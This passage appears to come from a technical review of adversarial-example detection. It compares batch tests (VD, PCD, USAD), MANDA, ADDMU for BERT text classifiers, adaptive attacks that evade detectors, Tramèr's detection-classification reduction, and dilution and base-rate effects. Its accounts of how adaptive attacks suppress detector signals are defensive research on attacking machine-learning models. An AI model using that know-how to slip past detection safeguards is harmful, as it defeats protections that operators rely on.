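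VD was instead the stronger statistic against attacks limited in L1, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. On CIFAR-10 with an L1 budget of 10, VD had a power of 0.977 and PCD had 0.231. PCD's power rose to 0.476 at a budget of 20 and 0.719 at 30. Against Sparse-PGD, which alters a limited number of pixels, both statistics had a power of 1.000 when the attack could change 50 or 100 pixels. For attacks limited in Euclidean length, Zhou and colleagues report near-perfect detection by PCD and USAD once the budget reached 64/255, or about 0.25.

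PCD also tends to need more queries than VD when VD works well. VD needed no more than ten queries to detect PGD at 4/255 on the ResNet-18, so PCD offered no advantage over it there. PCD's power against this attack was 0.486 with ten queries, 0.828 with 20 and 1.000 with 50. It beat SAMMD at every batch size, but MMD-DUAL did better with ten queries.

Zhou and colleagues also tested attacks made against different networks than the one that computes the features. They crafted adversarial examples at 4/255 against WideResNet-28, WideResNet-70 and a Swin transformer, and tested them with ResNet-18 features. PCD and USAD had a power of 1.000 in all 15 combinations of network and attack, and VD had a power of at least 0.993. SAMMD's power ranged from 0.193 to 0.792.

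These results are surprisingly good. VD detected PGD attacks on WideResNet-28 in 32% of batches with that network's own features, but in essentially all batches with ResNet-18 features. This may be because an attack moves the target network's features towards those of clean examples from the wrong class, while the features of another network, which the attack did not optimise, become more unusual. If so, an operator might do better to compute the statistics on a second network, although an attacker who knew about that network could include it in the attack.

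In a small test on video, the method flagged 81.5% of 65 attacked clips from two types of activity, with no false alarms. The reference set contained 40 frames from the clean version of a video, and the query set contained 40 frames from its attacked version. An operator would not normally have the clean version of a suspicious video. Neighbouring frames also resemble each other, so the permutation test's guarantee for independent inputs does not apply.

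### How much the combination adds

USAD's largest gain in the CIFAR-10 results was against PGD at 2/255, where its power was 0.925, compared with 0.687 for VD and 0.257 for PCD. The gain did not recur in a later experiment with the same classifier, attack and budget but 100 reference images instead of 50, where USAD had a power of 0.779 and VD 0.777. In a check of different kernel bandwidths, USAD was slightly below VD, at 0.762 to 0.770 compared with 0.776 to 0.778. PCD's power was only about 0.17 in both later experiments, so it could add little to the combined test.

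Zhou and colleagues compared USAD with a simpler rule that divides VD and PCD by their standard deviations on clean data and adds the results. At a perturbation size of 1/255, the simple sum had a power of 0.752 and USAD had 0.797. At 2/255, the simple sum had 0.755 and USAD had 0.779. The simple sum also did slightly worse than VD alone, which had 0.769 and 0.777 at these two sizes. From 3/255 upwards, the attack was too easy to detect for the comparison to show a difference.

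They attribute the difference to accounting for the correlation between VD and PCD. However, USAD also squares the two values before combining them, which favours attacks that leave one strong trace. With no correlation, v = 4 and p = 0 give the same simple sum as v = 2 and p = 2, but T is 16 in the first case and 8 in the second. PGD leaves mostly one trace at these budgets, so squaring might explain the gain even if the correlation were zero. A sum of squares without the correlation term would be a better comparison.

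The gains are also small relative to the sampling error. Each figure comes from 1,000 tests, which gives a standard error of about 0.013. If the two rules were tested on separate batches, the difference of 0.024 at 2/255 could be due to chance.

Adding MMD as a third statistic reduced the power at small budgets, from 0.769 to 0.611 at 1/255 and from 0.775 to 0.697 at 2/255. Power stayed at 1.000 from 3/255 upwards. A statistic that hardly responds to an attack still fluctuates on clean data, so including it raises the threshold. If the components were independent and standard normal, the 5% threshold for their sum of squares would rise from 5.99 with two components to 7.81 with three.

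Including MMD helps the test detect shifts that USAD misses, but lowers its power against weak attacks like those tested here. Including PCD also lowers power when only the spread changes, but the results on WideResNet-28 and ImageNet suggest that it is usually worth including.

### The cost of the noisy copies

PCD needs 200 extra passes through the network for every query, or 10,000 for a batch of 50. With 50 reference images and 50 queries, PCD took 0.117 seconds per test on CIFAR-10, about 7 times as long as VD, and 0.759 seconds on ImageNet, about 50 times as long. USAD took slightly longer than PCD, at 0.132 and 0.772 seconds. Zhou and colleagues expect that computing the matrices of the reference images in advance would at least halve the time.

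Fewer than 200 copies may be enough. With ten queries and PGD at 4/255, PCD had a power of 0.498 with 200 copies, 0.500 with 100 and only 0.348 with 50. The whole procedure took 0.643 seconds with 200 copies, 0.374 with 100 and 0.239 with 50. If the features are normally distributed, a variance estimated from 200 copies has a relative error of about 10%, which rises to 14% with 100 copies and 20% with 50. The error at 100 copies is evidently small relative to the differences between images, so using more copies brings little benefit.

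Even with 100 copies, PCD requires about 100 times as much computation per query. Zhou and colleagues suggest using VD alone where speed is critical. This is reasonable if VD works well on the network, which an operator would have to check first.

### Earlier detectors that pair two signals

*MANDA*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, paired a signal about position with one about noise before USAD did. It applies the pair to network intrusion detection, where a classifier labels internet traffic as benign or malicious. An attacker changes features such as the duration of a connection so that malicious traffic looks benign. The attacks in the paper leave categorical features such as the protocol unchanged, because changing them could stop the traffic from working as the attacker intends.

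MANDA tests one input at a time. Its position score assumes that altered malicious traffic still lies near other malicious traffic, whatever label the classifier gives it. A separate model assigns class probabilities p from the way labelled and unlabelled examples cluster, and the score compares them with the classifier's probabilities q:

‖p‖ + ‖q‖ − ‖p + q‖.

If both models are certain of the same class, the score is zero. If p = (1, 0) and q = (0, 1), it is 1 + 1 − 1.41 = 0.59. The noise score applies the same idea to noisy copies of the input. It subtracts the length of the average probability vector from the average length of the individual vectors. If half of the copies are classified as benign with certainty and half as malicious with certainty, the score is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29.

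MANDA's position score can therefore flag an input in the middle of a cluster of clean examples, if those examples belong to a different class from the one the classifier predicts. VD, by contrast, ignores labels but can detect an unusual spread.

A logistic regression combines the two scores. Unlike USAD, it needs adversarial examples for training. The table shows detection rates on NSL-KDD, a standard collection of network traffic, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Attacks could change each modifiable feature by up to 5% of its range.

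| Attack | Position score | Noise score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94.0% | 17.3% | 92.9% |
| BIM | 98.4% | 27.9% | 98.0% |
| C&W | 98.4% | 71.0% | 95.9% |

The combination did slightly worse than the position score alone in every row. Wang and colleagues give a rate of 98.41% for the combined detector in their abstract, but their detailed results list this figure for the position score against BIM.

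The combination was more useful on CICIDS2017, where the classifier also had to identify the type of intrusion. When 95% of FGSM attacks were caught, the false-alarm rate was 9.1% for the position score, 82.8% for the noise score and 6.7% for the combination. A signal that is almost useless alone can still improve a detector if its errors fall on different inputs from the other signal's. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor noise score to the use of a single noise level, since some pairs of classes lie much closer together than others. The noise score did much better when the classifier only had to separate one type of intrusion from benign traffic.

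They also tested C&W examples on NSL-KDD with larger gaps between the probabilities of the wrong and correct classes. As the gap rose from 0.1 to 0.8, the AUC of the noise score fell from 0.932 to 0.895. The AUC of the position score rose slightly, from 0.965 to 0.969, because the two models disagreed more, and that of the combined score rose from 0.952 to 0.980. This is good evidence that a position signal can compensate for a weaker noise signal, although the attack did not try to evade the position score.

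Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, found the same problem with depth in text classifiers. Attacks on text swap words or characters and usually stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the examples near the decision boundary. Yin and colleagues created "far-boundary" examples by continuing the search until the wrong class had a probability of at least 0.9, or 0.7 on one dataset. On film reviews, people rated how well these examples preserved the original meaning at 3.90 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.96 for ordinary adversarial examples.

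Yin and colleagues' own detector combines two scores. The first is a noise response that uses masking instead of pixel noise. The detector masks random words in 100 copies of a text and computes the average drop in the classifier's probability for its original label. The second score is dropout variance over ten runs. Yin and colleagues include it because they expect a model to be uncertain about inputs that lie off the data manifold, although it doesn't measure distance or spread.

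ADDMU converts each of the input's two scores into the share of clean texts that score at least as high, then multiplies the shares. If 5% of clean texts have a dropout variance at least as high as the input's and 10% have a masking score at least as high, the product is 0.005. If the scores are independent, Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.005 × (1 − ln 0.005), or about 0.03. Unlike USAD's weighting, this calculation doesn't account for correlation between the scores.

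The next table gives detection rates for TextFooler, a word-replacement attack, on the language model BERT at a false-alarm rate of 10%. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary adversarial examples and the second is for far-boundary ones. The first row uses only the classifier's highest probability, the second uses density in feature space, and the third uses distances to nearest neighbours.

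| Detector | Film reviews (SST-2) | News topics (AGNews) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 64.0%, 31.2% | 95.2%, 82.0% | 73.9%, 66.0% | 56.7%, 26.8% |
| Feature density | 62.9%, 31.9% | 96.0%, 71.9% | 72.0%, 31.5% | 46.3%, 43.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.0%, 20.7% | 94.5%, 66.6% | 73.8%, 54.8% | 37.2%, 27.2% |
| ADDMU | 67.1%, 62.0% | 99.2%, 97.5% | 78.7%, 72.8% | 68.9%, 53.6% |

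All four detectors performed worse on far-boundary examples, but ADDMU's performance fell much less than the others' on film reviews and news topics. The density and nearest-neighbour scores also dropped, even though these are global detectors and should not necessarily be hurt by an example lying further past the boundary. An attack that goes further into the wrong class may also bring the features closer to clean examples of that class.

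On far-boundary examples, the density and nearest-neighbour detectors scored below 50% on F1, which combines precision and detection rate. Yin and colleagues describe this as worse than random guessing, but the comparison is misleading because a random detector that flags 10% of all inputs has an F1 score of only 17% when half of the inputs are adversarial. The density detector had an F1 score of 45% and an AUC of 0.815 on film reviews, so it was much weaker than before but still far better than random.

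The relative strength of ADDMU's two signals depends on the task. Against ordinary TextFooler examples, the masking score alone caught 98.9% of them on news topics, while dropout variance alone caught 82.0%. On sentence pairs, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, dropout variance did better, catching 65.1% compared with 59.6% for masking. Combining the two signals gave the best result on 70 of 96 measures across all tasks and attacks.

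Some of the attacked texts that ADDMU missed were no longer adversarial by the usual definition, because the attack had changed their meaning and made the classifier's new label correct. When people relabelled the film reviews attacked by BAE, which uses a language model to choose new words, they found that the attack had reversed the actual sentiment in 60% of the examples that ADDMU missed, compared with 14% of those it caught. One attack, for example, changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen".

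"Far-boundary" is also a relative term. The examples farthest from the boundary in Wang and colleagues' test have a gap of only 2.2 between the logits, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9 with two classes. By contrast, He and colleagues ran the C&W attack on images with κ = 40, which sets a target gap of 40.

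## Attackers who know the detector, harmless shifts and rare attacks

Researchers measured most of the detection rates so far under favourable conditions that an operator can't count on. The attacker ignored the detector, every query in a batch was adversarial, and the clean queries came from the same collection as the reference images.

### Batch tests under adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the detector. Zhou and colleagues ran such attacks against three detectors. VD compares the feature spread of a batch with that of clean data, PCD compares how features vary under added noise, and USAD combines the two. The table shows each detector's power against these attacks for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255. The second column gives power against ordinary PGD for comparison.

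| Test | Ordinary PGD, 10 queries | Adaptive attack, 10 queries | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCD | 0.486 | 0.388 | 0.714 | 0.768 | 0.882 | 0.914 |
| VD | 1.000 | 0.186 | 0.326 | 0.416 | 0.546 | 0.614 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 0.818 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

VD lost by far the most power. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an attacker can suppress the change in spread fairly easily, but can't reduce the local instability as easily without weakening the attack. This is plausible, because very different sets of features can have the same total spread, while PCD compares the whole distribution of noise responses.

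However, each row comes from a different attack, tuned to that row's statistic, so the figures don't show how VD, PCD and USAD would compare on the same adversarial examples. PCD's smaller loss could mean that the local signal is harder to remove, or only that the attack on PCD was less successful.

The same doubt applies to USAD, whose power with ten queries was more than twice that of either component. An attacker has to keep both signals low at once, and reducing one may increase the other. But the combined statistic may also have been harder to optimise against, in which case a better attack would lower the 0.818. It would help to run USAD on the examples tuned to VD and to PCD as well, and to report the lowest power of the three.

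All three tests gained power as the batch grew. This fits Zhang and colleagues' bound, which implies that an attack must change the input distribution if it often fools the classifier. A larger batch makes the remaining change easier to detect, as long as the attacker keeps sending adversarial inputs.

Zhou and colleagues also tested an adaptive version of C&W on CIFAR-10. With batches of 50 queries, all adversarial, PCD flagged 41.5% of batches and USAD flagged 44.8%. Under the adaptive PGD attack, USAD caught essentially every batch of that size. Perturbation size probably explains much of the difference, since the C&W perturbations had an average Euclidean length of only 0.072, while a budget of 4/255 allows up to 0.87.

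In the same experiment, the per-example detector PFD caught none of the adversarial inputs. PFD, from *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024), is a network trained to distinguish clean images from images with artificial perturbations that imitate an attack. It does not measure how the classifier responds to noise, so its failure is little evidence about noise-based detectors.

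The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because USAD's 44.8% is a detection rate for batches and PFD's 0% is a rate for single inputs. Suppose a per-example detector flagged only 1.2% of attacked inputs and 0.1% of clean ones. If one flagged input in a batch of 50 were enough to raise an alarm, about 45% of adversarial batches and 5% of clean batches would raise one, much like USAD. A very weak signal in each input is therefore enough to produce USAD's result, but PFD did not provide even that.

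PFD did much better in its developers' earlier test, where the attacker also knew the detector. With a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, its AUC was between 0.902 and 0.918 against five attacks. The most likely explanation is that those attacks were too weak to find the adversarial examples that PFD misses. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the attacks were different and an AUC does not determine the detection rate at a particular threshold.

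### Distance scores under adaptive attack

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested GeoDetect, their set of distance scores for vision-language models, in the same way. The next table gives AUCs for attacks on the image embedding on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs.

| Model | k-NN, ordinary attack | k-NN, adaptive attack | LID, ordinary attack | LID, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
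| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 0.9999 | 0.6782 | 0.9845 | 0.8381 |
| CLIP (ViT) | 1.0000 | 0.6116 | 0.9937 | 0.3156 |
| ALBEF | 0.9975 | 0.5138 | 0.9499 | 0.7178 |
| TCL | 0.9610 | 0.5127 | 0.9088 | 0.7715 |

They write that GeoDetect "remains robust under this challenging setting". The table does not support this for k-NN, which fell from near-perfect detection to 0.61 on CLIP's vision transformer and to little better than guessing on ALBEF and TCL. LID held up better on three of the models, but it did worse than chance on the vision transformer, tending to score attacked photographs as more normal than clean ones. On COCO, LID's AUC under adaptive attack stayed between 0.838 and 0.931, which better supports their claim.

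Even these figures may be too favourable to the detector, because the attacker did not know which clean images the detector would use for comparison. In some cases the adaptive attack was also easier to detect than the ordinary one. For example, LID's AUC rose from 0.743 to 0.898 when the attack targeted ALBEF's fused representation on Flickr30k. An attacker who knows the detector would not choose an attack that is easier to detect, so 0.743 is the better estimate of LID's performance against such an attacker.

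In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) found even worse results for distance scores when they attacked several detectors directly with a budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, a simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between features had an AUC of 0.0055 and missed every attack at a threshold set for about 5% false alarms. Its AUC was 0.162 on SVHN and 0.118 on STL-10, another ten-class photograph dataset.

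An AUC of 0.0055 means that almost every attacked image was closer to the clean data than almost every clean image was. A two-sided threshold would catch many of these images, and a batch test should easily detect fifty unusually small distances together. But an attacker who expected such a test could presumably aim for ordinary distances instead.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far did much better with a second network that checks the classifier's label. They trained it on attacks against the network itself, and it uses neither distance from clean data nor a response to noise. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.791, and it caught 38.8% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. In an ablation, removing attacks against the network from its training lowered the AUC from 0.817 to 0.010. But the training covered only perturbations with a limit on the change to each pixel value, and the network caught just 2.7% of attacks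 when the limit was instead a Euclidean length of 3.0 for the whole perturbation.

### Robust detection implies robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, points out that earlier re-evaluations had broken many published detectors with adaptive attacks, and gives a theoretical reason to expect this.

A detector counts as robust on a clean image at distance ε if it accepts the image and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Tramèr proves that if a detector is robust in this sense on 80% of images, one can build a classifier that never rejects an image and labels at least 80% of images correctly under every perturbation up to ε/2.

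The classifier runs the detector on the incoming image x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier outputs the label it assigns to x̂. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs the label of that image.

Suppose x̂ is an altered version of a clean image x and lies within ε/2 of it. The search must succeed, because x is in range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x, and the detector correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance of x. The radius halves because the attacker and the search can each move the image by up to ε/2. A similar argument shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

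The construction is far too slow to use. For a detector that is robust at 8/255, the search covers changes of up to 4/255. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can then take up to nine levels, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ candidate images. No known method can search such a region both efficiently and reliably when the detector is a deep network.

Tramèr therefore uses the theorem mainly to check whether published claims are plausible. The classifier built from a detector needs no more training data than the detector did, and there is some evidence that data limits classifiers' robustness more than computing power does. So a claim about a detector is suspicious if it implies a far better classifier than anyone has built, even if nobody could run that classifier.

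For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 detector that missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks, with 20% false alarms, on a classifier with a 5% error rate. Even if these failures all fall on different images, the detector is robust on at least 100 − 19 − 20 − 5 = 56% of images. The attacks had a Euclidean length of up to 4.0. The theorem therefore gives a classifier with at least 56% accuracy against attacks of length up to 2.0, whereas the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

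The claims made for 12 of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art in 2021. These 12 included the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues and the LID detector of Ma and colleagues. The test of Roth and colleagues was one of the two exceptions, since it implied at least 66% accuracy at 4/255, below the best classifier's 79%. Most of the claims came from tests with fixed attacks that did not take the detector into account. Passing Tramèr's check makes a claim believable but does not show that the detector is robust.

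The theorem's converse concerns local uncertainty. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can serve as a detector that is robust at ε if it rejects every input that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. If this detector accepts an input x̂ within ε of a clean image x, the classifier gives every image within ε/2 of x̂ the same label as x̂. These include the image halfway between x̂ and x. The halfway image is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier labels it correctly, and the label of x̂ must be correct too.

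This detector is the strictest possible version of the local signal because it looks for any decision boundary within ε/2 instead of sampling with random noise. It also rejects every clean image that close to a boundary. Paiton and colleagues found that 98 of 100 clean images had a boundary within 0.25 on a normally trained network, so with ε = 0.5 the detector would reject at least 98 of them. This kind of guarantee therefore requires an already robust classifier.

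### Why the reduction does not cover batch tests

The proof relies on the detector accepting or rejecting each image individually. If the detector accepts an image near a clean one, the image's label must be correct. A batch test does not guarantee this, because a batch of 49 clean images and one adversarial image may well pass. The construction's central search could therefore find a batch that passes and still return a wrong label.

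Submitting 50 copies of the same image does not turn a batch test into a per-example detector either. Copies of a clean photograph have no spread, so VD would probably reject them too.

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) note in *Two Heads are Better than One* that the equivalence applies when the defender fixes the model before seeing the test inputs. They study a learner that first sees the whole batch, without labels, and may then reject some inputs. Suppose the classes are far enough apart that some classifier in the family under study withstands every perturbation of size 2ε. Seeing the batch then gives a guarantee against perturbations up to ε without rejection, and up to 3ε with rejection. However, the method behind the theorem may fail to find a suitable classifier.

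They also built a practical version, which reached 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best earlier result they cite, for a classifier that did neither, was 66.6%.

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove a guarantee that holds for perturbations of any size. For classifiers from a sufficiently simple family, a learner that is given all the test inputs and may abstain can achieve a low error rate on arbitrary inputs while rejecting few clean ones. However, Palumbo and colleagues report that this approach performed poorly with deep networks under strong attacks.

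Both results show that a defender can benefit from seeing many inputs together. They support USAD only indirectly, because they concern methods that use the batch to choose a classifier and then decide about each input, whereas USAD compares two samples and does not change the classifier. The reduction does not directly limit how robust USAD can be, but no theorem guarantees USAD's power against every adaptive attack.

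### Harmless shifts

A permutation test keeps false alarms at or below 5% only if clean queries and reference images have the same distribution. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of a slight difference by taking the reference images from CIFAR-10 and the clean queries from CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs in the same ten classes. They used 30 reference sets of 100 images, with 100 batches of 50 queries for each set.

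PCD flagged 7.77% of the clean CIFAR-10.1 batches and VD flagged 9.75%, almost twice the nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. Both flagged every batch of PGD examples at 4/255.

Zhou and colleagues suggest raising the threshold to tolerate small differences. When the threshold is set so that VD or PCD flags a given share of the CIFAR-10.1 batches, the detection rates for PGD are as follows.

| Share of CIFAR-10.1 batches flagged | PCD | VD |
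|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.57% | 99.93% |
| 3% | 99.90% | 100.00% |
| 5% | 99.93% | 100.00% |

The looser thresholds barely reduce detection here, because PGD at 4/255 changes both statistics far more than the move to CIFAR-10.1 does. The AUC for separating the two kinds of batch was 0.9996 for PCD and 1.0000 for VD.

This is an easy case, though, because VD detects the attack with as few as ten queries and CIFAR-10.1 closely resembles CIFAR-10. A new camera, worse lighting or a run of pictures from one class could change the features much more. In the early MMD tests by Grosse and colleagues, blurred digits scored higher than attacked ones. Weaker attacks also leave less room to loosen the threshold. VD had a power of only 0.043 against FGSM at 1/255 on ImageNet, so tolerating any shift there would leave it with almost no power.

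Raising the threshold also loses the permutation test's guarantee. The operator has to collect examples of acceptable shifts and set the threshold from them, and the false-alarm rate then holds only for similar shifts. Zhou and colleagues leave a formal version of this test, with its own guarantee, to future work.

Replacing the reference set with recent queries would keep it up to date, but any adversarial queries among them would become part of the data that the test treats as clean.

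### How clean queries dilute the signal

Let η be the share of adversarial inputs in a stream of queries. If η is 0.1, one query in ten is adversarial. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread of a distribution is 1 minus the average similarity of two independent examples, so the effect of mixing follows from the three kinds of pair that two queries can form. Both are clean with probability (1 − η)², both are adversarial with probability η², and one is of each kind with probability 2η(1 − η). The average similarity is therefore

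(1 − η)²a + η²b + 2η(1 − η)c,

where a is the average similarity of two clean examples, b that of two adversarial ones, and c that of a clean and an adversarial example. Since MMD² = a + b − 2c, one can replace 2c by a + b − MMD². The terms then simplify, and the spread of the mixture is

V_mix = (1 − η)V_clean + ηV_adv + η(1 − η)MMD²,

where V_clean and V_adv are the spreads of clean and adversarial examples on their own. The change that VD measures, before squaring, is

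V_mix − V_clean = η[V_adv − V_clean + (1 − η)MMD²].

In the earlier example, clean features are equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and adversarial ones −1, 1 or 3. If every query is adversarial, the spread changes by 0.26. MMD² is 0.137, so if one query in ten is adversarial, the spread changes by 0.1 × (0.26 + 0.9 × 0.137) = 0.038, about 15% as much.

Because of the MMD term, VD can detect some attacks better when they affect only part of a batch. For example, VD misses an attack that moves every query from 0, 1 and 2 to 10, 11 and 12. But if only half of the queries move, the batch consists of two distant groups and its spread rises by a quarter of MMD², or 0.38 in this example.

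The MMD term can also make an attack harder for the test to detect. If adversarial features are more tightly packed than clean ones, V_adv − V_clean is negative and the MMD term counteracts it. With values of −0.2 and 0.4 respectively, the spread does not change at all when half of the queries are adversarial. PCD might still detect such a batch.

Mixing moves the average vector of the noise responses a fraction η of the way from the clean average to the adversarial average. PCD is a squared distance, so at η = 0.1 it is only 1% of its full value.

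### How many queries compensate for dilution

A weak signal needs a larger sample. If each group's average has a sampling variance of σ² divided by its size, the difference between n reference images and m queries has a variance of

σ²/n + σ²/m = σ²/N, where N = nm/(n + m).

N is the effective sample size. The random error in the comparison is proportional to 1/√N, and the signal is roughly proportional to the adversarial share, η. If η halves, √N must double to keep the same ratio of signal to error, so N must be four times as large. Zhou and colleagues derive this rule from bounds on the error of the test. It assumes that the difference between clean and adversarial inputs stays about the same. If the statistic doesn't respond to the attack, a larger sample won't help.

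Adding queries without adding reference images soon stops helping much, because N cannot exceed the number of reference images. With 100 reference images, 50 queries give an N of 33, and 1,000 queries give only 91. The next table shows how often USAD flagged mixed batches on CIFAR-10, with 100 reference images and PGD at 8/255, twice the budget of the earlier tests. It also includes MMD-DUAL, the best of the MMD tests at the 10% share.

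| Queries | N | USAD, 10% adversarial | MMD-DUAL, 10% adversarial | USAD, 5% adversarial | USAD, 1% adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33 | 0.650 | 0.189 | 0.150 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.839 | 0.311 | 0.273 | 0.089 |
| 200 | 67 | 0.889 | 0.378 | 0.319 | 0.061 |
| 500 | 83 | 0.928 | 0.511 | 0.366 | 0.061 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 0.961 | 0.578 | 0.396 | 0.067 |

At 1% of 50 queries, the number of adversarial inputs rounds down from half to zero, so the figure of 0.044 is a false-alarm rate. In the rest of that column, USAD flagged only a few more batches than it would have by chance, even when 10 of 1,000 queries were adversarial.

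The results are consistent with the rule. With 10% adversarial inputs and an N of 33, USAD had a power of 0.650. With 5%, it should need an N of about 133 to reach the same power. N can't get that high with 100 reference images, and at an N of 91 the power was only 0.396. With 1,000 queries, an operator could reach 133 by modestly increasing the reference images from 100 to 154. For 1% adversarial inputs, N would have to be about 3,300, which takes roughly 6,700 queries and as many reference images.

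A larger sample also makes the test more sensitive to harmless shifts. If a harmless change affects every query and is a tenth as large as the effect of an attack, it moves PCD's average as far as an attack on a tenth of the queries. No sample size can separate the two by this distance alone. The looser thresholds that worked well on CIFAR-10.1 might therefore miss attacks on a small share of the queries. Zhou and colleagues tested these thresholds only on batches in which every query was adversarial.

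### When VD alone does better

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues varied the share of clean inputs in batches of 50, with PGD at 4/255.

| Share of clean inputs | PCD | VD | USAD | MMDAgg | MMD-DUAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| 40% | 0.356 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.806 |
| 60% | 0.142 | 0.998 | 0.900 | 0.548 | 0.274 |
| 80% | 0.066 | 0.778 | 0.350 | 0.096 | 0.068 |

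With 80% clean inputs, VD flagged more than twice as many batches as USAD. At that proportion, PCD flagged batches at close to its false-alarm rate, so including it in USAD mainly raised the threshold.

Adding a component without a signal would not normally reduce power this much. If the two components were independent and normally distributed, adding a useless one would lower the power from 0.78 to about 0.68. USAD's power fell to 0.350, so the weighting or the skewed distributions of the real statistics must make the loss larger. An operator who worries mainly about diluted attacks could run VD separately, although VD also lost the most power under adaptive attack. Running both tests and acting on either alarm would require a stricter significance level for each to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

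### Base rates

Per-example detectors do not suffer from dilution in the same way, because clean queries do not change an adversarial input's score. But when attacks are rare, most of their alarms can be false. Zhou and colleagues consider 1,000 queries and a per-example detector with a 5% false-alarm rate, which flags about 50 clean inputs. If 1% of the queries are adversarial, five out of six alarms are false even if the detector catches all ten attacks. If 0.1% are adversarial, there is one attack and about 50 false alarms.

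The false-alarm rate therefore has to be well below the share of adversarial inputs. Wan and Yang's detector would meet this requirement in both cases, with about 0.3 false alarms per 1,000 queries, but its high detection rate was measured on attacks that did not take the detector into account.

The same arithmetic applies to batches. Suppose an operator tests 10,000 batches of 50 queries, and in 100 of those batches 10% of the inputs are adversarial. At USAD's power of 0.650, the test flags 65 of the attacked batches. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean batches, so only about 12% of the alarms are real. In each attacked batch the test flags, the operator still has to find the five adversarial inputs among the 50.
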